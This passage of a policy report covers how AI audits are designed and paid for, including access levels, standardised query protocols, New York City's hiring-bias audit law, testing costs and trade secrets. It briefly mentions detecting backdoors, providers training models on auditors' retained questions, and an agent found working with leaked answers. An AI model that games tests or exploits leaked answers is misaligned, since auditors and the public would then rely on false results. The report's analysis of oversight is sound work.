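Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought heavy investment might make them feasible during 2027. AAL-3 would go further than most embedded assessments because the auditor could examine anything in the company for years.

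The two sets of levels don't match exactly. AAL-1 includes the model's output scores, while Charnock and colleagues add output probabilities only at AL2. The bigger difference is that an auditor could have AL3 access to one model and still know nothing about the company's other models, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A company may tightly control its main product while its staff use a riskier internal model, which even a perfect audit of the product would not reveal.

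Charnock and colleagues also write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but they are thinking of cases such as a backdoor, which is very hard to find with queries even if the auditor has the whole training dataset. They allow some substitution when estimating averages, because output probabilities give more information per query and can partly make up for a short test. Their claim seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues' exchange rates, but both positions are reasonable if an auditor can use extra queries to measure something common and not to find something that almost never appears.

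Each level is therefore suited to some audit questions and excessive or inadequate for others:

| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Access level | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different acceptance rates? | Enough queries | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Queries to a version without them | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| Could further training restore a harmful ability? | Fine-tuning | AL2 | Above AAL-1 |
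| Did the provider report only its good test results? | Full records of internal tests | AL3 | AAL-2 |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Gradients and activations | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| Is the company hiding a large training run? | Records of all its computing use | None | AAL-3 |

Both proposals are meant for the most advanced models, so neither is well suited to hiring software. The lowest level would already give an auditor comparing acceptance rates the right kind of access, and the auditor would gain more from extra queries than from a higher level. Brundage and colleagues ask for generous query limits, but neither proposal sets a number. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, queries and computing power together for each type of audit.

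## What a standardised query protocol fixes, and what it misses

An auditor with enough queries and the right access still has to decide what to send and how to score the answers. A standardised protocol settles this beforehand. It is a fixed procedure for inputs, settings, scoring and reporting that auditors apply unchanged to different models. It has nine parts:

| Part | What the protocol could fix for a hiring model | What could happen otherwise |
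|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 pairs of profiles that differ only in the name | The auditor happens to pick jobs with an unusually small gap |
| Model version | One dated version | The provider updates the model halfway through |
| System instructions | The exact text that the hiring product uses | An added line about fairness changes the answers |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks its words | Two auditors' results differ for this reason alone |
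| Tools | No web search | The model finds a real person with the applicant's name |
| Repetitions | One answer per profile | One auditor keeps the first answer, another the majority of five |
| Scoring | An unclear answer counts as a no | Auditors discard unclear answers, which may be commoner for one group |
| Pass mark | The whole confidence interval for the gap lies below 5 points | One auditor accepts a 4-point gap and another doesn't |
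| Report | Counts for each group, and every departure from the procedure | Readers can't redo the arithmetic |

Leaving even one part of a protocol undefined can change the verdict. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any prompt in a test set. The protocol requires five attempts per prompt and a failure rate below 5%, but doesn't define "failure rate". One auditor counts answers, finds that about 2% are harmful, and passes the model. Another counts a prompt as failed if any of its five answers is harmful, finds that about 10% of prompts fail (1 − 0.98⁵), and fails the model. Neither auditor made an error, and a larger test set would make each more confident without resolving the disagreement.

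### Why queries suit a standard test

Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can keep using a query-based test after the developer changes the model's architecture. A test that reads a particular internal layer would probably need redesigning.

They contrast this with auditing a company whose staff make the hiring decisions. The auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them all the same applications and watch them decide. The staff could easily pretend to prefer different applicants than they normally would. A provider can also make its software behave differently for an audit, but the auditor can at least run the same 2,000 applications through it again next month.

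A standardised query protocol helps mainly by making models' results comparable, because differences between them can't come from different questions. A second auditor can rerun the protocol to check the first auditor's results, and a regulator can rerun it after an update to find out whether the model got worse. If providers have to use the protocol, they can't run several defensible tests and publish only the one they passed.

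Fixed steps are also easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their audit company, Eticas.ai, built software for the calculations required by New York City's Local Law 144. They still had trouble with data reliability and with the law's measure of bias. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, so its law is the best place to see how a fixed calculation works in practice.

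### The calculation in Local Law 144

The formula comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share whom the tool moves forward, and then

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Employers have to publish the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, so readers can check the arithmetic.

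The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In the absence of a pass mark, many people use the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidance, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to look more closely.

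The city's rules include an invented example with about 2,600 applicants. Two of its comparisons show how much depends on the missing pass mark:

| Comparison | Size of the less selected group | Impact ratio | How often chance alone would produce so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White applicants | 390 | 0.84 | Less than 1% of the time |
| Native American women and White men | 17 | 0.79 | About 37% of the time |

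An auditor using the four-fifths rule would flag the result for Native American women but not the one for Black applicants, while an auditor using a significance test would do the reverse. Correcting for all the comparisons between racial groups would make the result for Black applicants borderline. The four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size, and selecting one more Native American woman would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

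The rules also let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. Theirs is the only ratio in the example below the usual threshold of 0.8, so two auditors could both follow the rules while only one published a ratio below the threshold. The auditor who left it out would still have to justify the exclusion and report the group's size and selection rate.

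Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the city's example of such an audit, the groups of sixteen Hispanic men and four Pacific Islander men tie for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth Pacific Islander had also scored above the median, Hispanic men's ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. The auditor couldn't have excluded the four men, because they make up slightly more than 2% of the 168 applicants.

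Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object to the scoring measure itself because it considers only whether each score is above the median. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the top tenth are all men. An employer who interviewed only the top tenth would then interview no women.

### Past records before queries

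Local Law 144 allows test data only where historical data are too scarce for a "statistically significant" audit, so a standard audit usually involves no queries. The department has set no requirements for statistical significance or for how to construct test data, leaving both to the auditor. Cen and Alur warn that different ways of constructing the test data could produce very different results.

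The preference for records makes missing information a bigger problem. In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, more than all the Native American and Pacific Islander applicants combined. The auditor must not infer the missing details, and the published summary only has to give the number of these people. If people who decline to state their race fare differently from those who state it, the ratios for small groups could be quite wrong.

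An auditor who sent the tool pairs of invented applicants would avoid this gap. Records and invented applicants have different weaknesses, so a better rule would probably require audits to use both where the auditor can query the tool.

### When pooled figures hide a gap

The department lets several employers rely on one audit of their combined data, even if they used the tool to fill different types of job. Combining the data can hide large differences between men's and women's selection rates within each type. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 of each apply for office jobs. The tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for the warehouse jobs, and 40% of men and 60% of women for the office jobs. The combined impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for each type of job is 0.67.

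*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found a similar problem in real recommendations that one vendor, pymetrics, made to many employers. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the data covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions. The researchers found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool's selection rates failed the four-fifths rule for their group. If the tool had advanced these groups at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that averages across all positions had concealed the problem.

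The researchers argue that auditors should analyse each position separately, which also fits how American employment law assesses a hiring process. This needs much more data, and they could include only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. With so many positions, some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance, so a protocol that analyses positions separately needs to correct for multiple tests. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the applicants in each group may differ in ways that matter for the job.

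A narrow audit can also miss what happens around the tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, from registration to hiring. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. The paper found five disparities when it examined stages and job types separately. The impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

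They conclude that an audit like New York's would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is fair for the overall ratio, although the law doesn't require auditors to give a verdict. But the disparities came from the jobs on offer, the staff's choice of keywords, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and the employers' own decisions. An auditor who found the disparities by querying the software could not have determined how much the software contributed to them.

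### Who published an audit, and who checked

Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants, and 11 employers had published both.

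These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they use it in any of these ways. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, which is the situation *Null Compliance* is named after. The sample also came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

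Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, 9 of 386, were below 0.8. People in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that threshold. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because publishing them could help someone sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

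The problem here is more with reporting than with calculation. Even when a protocol fixes the test, the provider can still decide whether anyone sees the result. The obvious remedy is to have the auditor file every completed audit in a public register. The city has no such register, and employers post reports on their own websites, where the students often couldn't find them.

Official checks weren't much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt)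 says these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The city had a workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it, so the lack of a fixed procedure may explain part of the disagreement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mostly on complaints, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about.

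Enforcement may be getting tougher under a commissioner who took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspections could lead companies to publish more audits, but they wouldn't correct a calculation that combines different jobs.

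### What a fixed test loses

A fixed test covers only what its designers chose to measure. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity. The original plaintiff in the Workday lawsuit alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, so even a perfect audit result would leave the age and disability claims untested.

A protocol's questions also become outdated. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model favoured White names, and nine of the later models favoured Black ones. All nine would have passed a protocol written in 2023 to detect only bias against Black-named applicants. A two-sided test would have been easy to design, but nobody can anticipate every change of this kind. Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated even faster, because new models can do things that the tests' designers never thought to ask about.

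Developers can also aim for the pass mark. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and developers have strong incentives to reach a ratio of 0.8. A tool that selects 50% of one group and 40% of another reaches it exactly, despite a gap of ten percentage points. If developers train the tool on the test questions, its score may improve without changing how it treats real applicants.

A standardised protocol fits unusual systems badly. The city's formula works for tools that select, classify or score people. An assistant that writes a recruiter a paragraph about each applicant may do none of these. An auditor would first have to convert the paragraphs into yes-or-no answers, and the choice of method could determine the audit's result. The assistant might also fall outside the law, because the law covers tools that output a prediction or a classification.

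### Secret questions and retained queries

Publishing the test questions lets anyone check their quality and repeat the audit. It also lets the provider prepare the model for them. This can happen unintentionally, because developers collect training data from the web, and that data may include the questions.

Secret questions prevent this only until the auditor uses them, because the provider receives every query and may keep a copy. Suppose an auditor sends 500 secret questions and the model fails 20, or 4%. The provider finds the 20 failures in its copy and trains the model to answer them correctly. If the auditor sends the same 500 questions next year, the model may pass them all. That result would normally suggest a failure rate below 0.6%, but the rate on similar questions outside the set could still be about 4%.

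A ban on keeping auditors' queries would keep the questions usable for longer, but providers have good reasons to keep them. A provider that fails an audit needs the failed queries to fix the model or challenge the scoring. It may also monitor all traffic for misuse, and an audit for dangerous abilities looks a lot like misuse. The auditor usually can't confirm that the provider deleted anything, unless the test runs on secure hardware like the kind AVERI used with Google's model.

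It is more practical to assume that the provider has seen every question that has been used once. The auditor writes a large pool of questions, draws a new sample for each audit, and publishes the used ones so that outsiders can check them. Repeating a small set of questions helps the auditor compare results from year to year. If a model does much better on these than on new questions of similar difficulty, the auditor has reason to suspect that the provider trained on them. The drawback is that somebody has to keep writing good questions.

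### Standards for tests, auditors and reports

Outside hiring, the main standards set out how to organise a test or an audit, but mostly leave organisations to choose the questions and the pass mark. NIST, the American standards agency, published an outline for a broad standard on AI testing in 2025. In January 2026 it published voluntary draft guidance on how to choose and run automated tests of language models and report the results.

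A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's AI Act. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, concerned providers' quality management, which covers how a company organises its work. Two companies could therefore both follow it and test their models quite differently.

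ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the auditing organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It goes further than New York City's law, which requires only that auditors be impartial and have no financial interest in the tool or its users. The city doesn't approve auditors. But an organisation that is good at judging a company's procedures may have little experience of designing tests for a model.

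Other proposals concern the report. Staufer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that every evaluation come with an "audit card". It would state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports left out important context such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine fields for fairness audits, the first three of which establish what the audit compared. It notes that regulators work from the report and don't see the code behind it.

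If two auditors used different tests, better reports would let readers see that the tests differed, but would not make the audits comparable. Better reporting is easier to achieve than comparability, and auditors can adopt it without waiting for a standard.

### A fixed core with a free part

The alternative to a fixed test is open-ended probing, in which the auditor follows up whatever looks suspicious. A good auditor can find failures this way that no standard test covers. But the result depends heavily on the auditor's skill and effort, so a regulator can't tell whether a provider with three reported failures is worse than one with none, or just had a better auditor. A provider that chooses its own auditor also has a reason to pick an undemanding one.

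Combining a standardised test with free exploration seems best for most audits. Every system takes the same core test, and the auditor uses the remaining queries to explore freely. Only the core results can be used to compare providers. A serious failure found during exploration can count against a system, but finding nothing there shouldn't cancel a failure in the core. Auditors can add newly discovered failures to the next version of the core test so that it goes out of date more slowly.

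The protocol should also reserve a minimum share of the queries, such as a fifth, for the free part, and require the auditor to describe how they used it. Otherwise the free part may go unused. Under Local Law 144, for example, the required calculations are only a minimum, and an auditor is free to analyse each position separately or to investigate age. But the employer hires the auditor and has to publish the results, so it has little reason to ask for anything more.

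## What standardised audits cost providers and auditors

A fixed test makes results comparable, but every run takes money, staff time and computing capacity. Auditors consider an audit efficient if it yields many reliable findings for the money, staff and time it takes, while providers consider it efficient if it uses little computing capacity and engineering time and hardly delays a release. These aims can conflict. A test of 100 prompts in one afternoon uses almost none of the provider's resources, but may give the auditor no reliable findings. If the provider raises the auditor's query limit, the auditor finishes sooner, but the provider has less capacity for its customers.

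### Where the money and time go

| Cost | Who mostly bears it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Auditor, unless the provider gives free access | Number and length of the answers |
| Grading | Auditor | Number of answers, and how hard they are to judge |
| Writing and setting up tests | Auditor | Number of different tests |
| Expert staff | Both | Number of audits, and how unusual each system is |
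| Higher query limits | Provider | Number of auditors testing at once |
| Accounts with filters lifted | Provider | Number of people to vet and monitor |
| Old versions kept available | Provider | Number of versions, and how long each one stays |
| Access before release | Provider | Length of the test period |

Grading can be very cheap or cost more than the test itself. *FutureSim* (2026) tests agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) on replayed world events. A cheap model matched answers to outcomes in over 10,000 queries for less than $50. PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers, is much harder to grade. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), grading each attempt costs $66 with a small model but would cost about $830 with a stronger one. Grading all 20 papers with the stronger model would cost roughly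 $16,600, twice the cost of running the agent.

Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

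The number of experts an audit needs depends on its scope. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors can't check a role that none of them understands. That is reasonable for an audit of a whole company, but excessive for a test that changes the names on job applications. METR's review of the Hugging Face breach took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and $400,000 worth of model usage, which OpenAI provided for free.

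Providers must spend staff time deciding who gets an account with lifted filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company's safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. An auditor with an ordinary account could therefore measure the wrong model. Security and life sciences teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

The time an audit takes before release is probably the largest burden on the provider, and the hardest to value in money. Outside evaluators have sometimes had a week or less, although the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer periods need more supervision by the provider's staff and may delay the release. Longer periods can also hurt the auditor, because the provider may change the model so much in those 20 days that the results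 no longer apply to the released version.

Some testers told Axios in July that they now get days instead of weeks for testing, and often share a single rate-limited endpoint with other testers. If an endpoint answers ten requests a minute, an audit of 50,000 queries would take about three and a half days running continuously, or about two weeks if four teams shared the endpoint equally. With only one week of shared access, each team would have to drop about half its queries.

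### A budget for 100 million tokens

Suppose a protocol has 10,000 prompts and the auditor sends each one five times. Providers charge by the token, a word or word fragment. If each prompt and its answer come to 2,000 tokens together, one version of a model needs

10,000 × 5 × 2,000 = 100 million tokens.

Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the total cost depends on how many of each are used. The table uses 500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, at the December 2026 list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*. Both companies charge half price for batch requests, which they answer later.

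| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One version | One version, in batches | Twelve versions a year, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $19,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $95 | $48 | $570 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $40 | $20 | $240 |

Tests with one-word answers cost far less. If a job posting and a profile together come to 1,000 tokens, 2,000 matched pairs cost about $32 with Claude Fable 5.2. The provider of a compliant tool with a 4-point gap might need 78,000 queries to show that it complies, which would cost about $620. The price of queries is therefore a poor reason to refuse a fairness audit of a language model, though it may be a better reason when the auditor has to submit applications to a hiring product by hand.

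Checking for rare failures costs more. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 answers without a failure, which would cost $19,200 with Claude Fable 5.2 at full price. A regulator could afford that, but it is beyond the budget of many university researchers.

The budget leaves out some large items. Models that reason before answering produce more output. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 10,000 tokens per prompt instead of 1,500, one version would cost $20,200. Automated grading at *FutureSim*'s rate would add about $250, although judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than matching it to a known outcome. If a person also checked 1% of the answers, at three minutes each, the work would take 25 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $2,500, more than the model usage costs in batches.

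Prices also change between versions. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens for Fable 5.1, and the same audit was 20% cheaper on the next version. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. This helps auditors less than customers, who can switch to a cheaper model once it is good enough, because auditors have to test whichever model the provider has released. Repeating an old audit can cost more than testing a new model. For example, OpenAI still charges $30 and $60 for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

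### Why agent tasks cost so much more

*AutoformBench* (2026) had nine models each attempt 341 tasks that required putting advanced mathematics into a form a computer can check. The 3,069 attempts cost $125,606, or about $41 each. At that rate, the $3,200 that pays for 50,000 short answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would pay for 78 attempts, and 50,000 attempts would cost about $2 million. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would cost an auditor about $12 million.

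Most agent tests are cheaper than this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has only 40 tasks, all in construction finance. Repeating each task five times would cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, and between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models.

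The price of the model explains much of the range. Running the Earth science tasks of *EarthVerse* (2026) cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5 and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A provider that charges more for its model therefore makes it more expensive to audit. *FutureSim* avoided the usual rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by using monthly coding plans at about $220 each, and suggests that the API might have cost ten times as much.

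The software around the model also affects the cost. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, one combination of model and software completed 40% of the web-browsing tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. If a protocol prescribes inefficient software, every auditor who follows it wastes money. Published costs are a rough guide at best, because researchers count tokens differently. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) had to recalculate the costs in 58,197 records before comparing them.

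Repeating each task multiplies the cost of an audit. Kapoor and colleagues spent $40,000, mostly on one attempt per task, and eight attempts would have cost about $320,000. But a single attempt can be misleading. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% to 25% when it has to complete the same task in all eight attempts.

An auditor also has to decide how much an agent may spend on each task. A model that can't break into a computer for $10 might manage it for $100. A common practice is to raise the limit until the success rate levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this gives no definite result if the rate never does. A protocol for agents therefore has to fix a spending limit, and a result obtained within that limit is little evidence of what attackers with more money could do.

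### When a standard test saves money

Suppose designing a standard test costs F and each use of it costs c, while an audit designed for one system costs B. The standard test is cheaper overall once the number of audits N satisfies

N > F / (B − c).

If a standardised audit costs $200,000 to design and $10,000 per use, and an individually designed audit costs $50,000, the standardised audit breaks even after five uses. It would save $1.8 million across fifty similar chatbots, but if it fitted only three unusual hiring products, it would cost $80,000 more than designing an audit for each.

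Shared software can make c much smaller. Before Kapoor and colleagues built theirs, setting up a single set of agent tasks could take a person a week. Their software cut this to hours. It also cut testing from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of machines at once. But someone has to maintain shared software. For example, an update to OpenAI's API broke several of the agents they were testing.

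Charnock and colleagues also expect that auditors and providers who follow a common standard will spend less staff time negotiating each evaluation.

These savings shrink when a protocol requires irrelevant tests. If a protocol required a weapons test for a tool that only scores applicants, the auditor would pay to run questions that the tool can only answer with a number. When four fifths of a test is irrelevant to a system, each useful answer costs five times as much. A protocol can avoid most of this waste by dividing its questions into modules and stating which kinds of system each module is required for.

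The other common worry is that auditors will rerun everything after a trivial update. This hardly matters for short prompts, because rerunning the full 10,000-prompt protocol in batches with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1,600. Paying experts on both sides to debate whether the update was trivial would probably cost more. Agent tests are much more expensive. *AutoformBench* cost about $14,000 per model, so monthly reruns would cost about $167,000 a year.

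Test periods are even harder to repeat. If a provider released a version every month and each needed 20 working days of outside testing, the auditors would be busy for 240 of the roughly 250 working days in a year. Even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose, which they suggest for minor updates, would reduce the access and paperwork required but not the time.

Standardisation and efficiency conflict only sometimes. A standard test is efficient if auditors can run it on many systems, most of its questions apply to each system, and rerunning it takes little work compared with deciding whether to rerun it. Tests of chatbots for bias or harmful answers usually meet these conditions. Long agent tasks, tests by human experts and audits of unusual products often don't.

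### Cheaper designs and what they give up

The easiest way to cut the worked budget is to send each prompt once instead of five times. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, and if the correlation between them is 0.8, the usual correction makes 50,000 answers worth about 11,900 independent ones. Dropping the repeats gives 10,000 answers for a fifth of the price. Auditors estimating the average failure rate lose very little precision this way, but they need the repeats to measure whether the model answers consistently.

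Smaller sets of questions can save more. Researchers have cut one standard knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports 100- to 200-fold reductions for a larger collection of tests, with models ranked in nearly the same order. Tests of agents can't be reduced nearly as much. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had completed, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. Even in the least favourable comparison, the best reduced tests ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

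The reduced tests were much worse at predicting agents' actual scores, and Ndzomga advises against using them for claims about absolute ability. That makes them unsuitable for most audits, which measure a model against a fixed pass mark. A regulator who wants to know whether a model fails less than 5% of the time learns little from hearing that it fails less often than a competitor's.

The method also drops the tasks that matter most in an audit of dangerous abilities. In *AutoformBench*, 125 of the 341 tasks were solved by only one of the nine models or by none, and these tasks accounted for 52% of the cost. Removing them would cut the cost by about half, but an auditor would then miss the first model to do something that no earlier model could.

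*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps every task but stops an attempt once its outcome looks predictable. The potential saving is large, since 62% of the spending in *AutoformBench* went on failed attempts. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the method substantially reduced token use and preserved success rates and rankings. However, the predictions are based on how other agents behaved, so the method could cut off a new model that recovers from mistakes late in a task. An auditor could limit this risk by letting a random tenth of the attempts run to the end and counting how many predictions were wrong.

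In experiments by Hartmann and colleagues, choosing questions adaptively cut the number of queries by more than 90% in favourable cases. But each model then gets different questions, which removes the simplest guarantee that results are comparable. The auditor needs a statistical model to put the results on one scale, and a provider that fails the audit has grounds to dispute the statistical model.

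Re-auditing only when something changes avoids unnecessary repeat audits. Brundage and colleagues propose combining automated monitoring with reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. It is hard to decide which changes count as major, and a provider that decides for itself has a reason to call most changes minor.

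An auditor could instead run a tenth of the prompts after every change, and the full set only if the result moves. This saves 90% of the prompts when the result stays the same, but misses small changes. With one answer to each prompt, 10,000 prompts per version give an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has risen from 5% to about 6%. With 1,000 prompts, the rate would have to rise to about 8% for the same chance. Several small increases could each go unnoticed, so the auditor should compare every version with the last full audit as well as with the version before it.

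Sharing results may save the most money, because different groups keep paying for the same tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university, an audit organisation and a journalist who test overlapping models on overlapping questions and each publish a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends publishing individual answers in a common format called Every Eval Ever. The article comes from people who use and promote that format, but the argument holds for any format that records the prompts, settings and model version.

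Shared results are useful only if later auditors can trust them. After expensive testing, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect the records and found that one of their agents had been working with leaked answers. They could not have done this from a published score alone. Auditors who rely on the same run also repeat its mistakes. Rerunning a random sample of the shared tests would catch many of these for a small part of the original cost. Secret questions are harder to share because each additional auditor could leak them.

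### Who pays

If rules fix an auditor's access, queries and computing power together, as Goyal and colleagues recommend, they must also specify who pays. The provider can most easily afford to, and answering queries presumably costs it less than the list price. But an auditor whose income depends on the audited company has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and to work under standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

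Free access also makes auditors dependent on providers, even when providers don't pay them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short test periods, limited access and expensive tests all stem from this. METR's unpaid review of the Hugging Face breach relied on free use of OpenAI's models.

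Auditors who fund their own work are more independent but can't afford expensive tests. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost over $150,000. A university team could still run the hiring test for a few hundred dollars, so if auditors had to pay, there would be many fairness audits but few agent tests. The companies that build the most capable agents would then be almost the only ones able to test them thoroughly.

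A common fund could cover the expensive tests. Providers would pay into it according to their revenue, and a regulator would choose the auditor. Providers would still pay for the audits but could not reward a favourable result. They would also have less reason to limit the auditor's queries, since their contributions would stay the same, although the queries would still use their computing capacity and time.

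Contributions based on revenue would also help small providers. A $100,000 audit costs 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $1 million, but 0.001% for a company that earns $10 billion. A start-up's model may be cheap to query, but expert staff cost about the same whoever built the model. If every provider had to buy the same audit, some small companies would leave the market, reducing competition.

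Fixed costs favour large auditors too. An organisation that audits twenty models can spread the cost of its software and test questions across all of them, and it already knows whom to call at each provider. Free software like Kapoor and colleagues' reduces this advantage. So do standard tests, because less experienced staff can run them while the few experts concentrate on open-ended probing. Neither helps a small auditor get early access to an unreleased model, because the provider decides whom to invite.

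## Trade secrets: what queries reveal and what providers withhold

Providers often cite trade secrets as a reason to limit what auditors see. Cen and Alur see an advantage in black-box access because it "does not require direct access to proprietary algorithms or data". However, an auditor can still infer proprietary information from a model's answers.

### What the law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has nearly the same test. The weights of a closed model easily qualify, and a training method or the cut-off in a hiring tool may too.

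Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the secret. The directive expressly lets people learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product on public sale, unless they have accepted a valid duty not to. American law doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. The law therefore gives little protection to what any customer can discover with a few queries. The provider's terms of use matter a great deal, because they may create a duty not to learn secrets this way.

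The number of queries can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. An American appeals court held that, although anyone could get a single quote, the whole collection could still be a trade secret and taking it with a bot could be improper. An audit of a few thousand queries is far smaller.

Trade secret law also doesn't stop a legislature from requiring disclosure to an auditor. A provider that shares a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement normally keeps its legal protection. Sharing it without one could suggest that the provider hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Some legislatures have exempted trade secrets anyway. According to Cen and Alur, the risk assessment requirement in California's privacy law doesn't oblige a business to divulge them.

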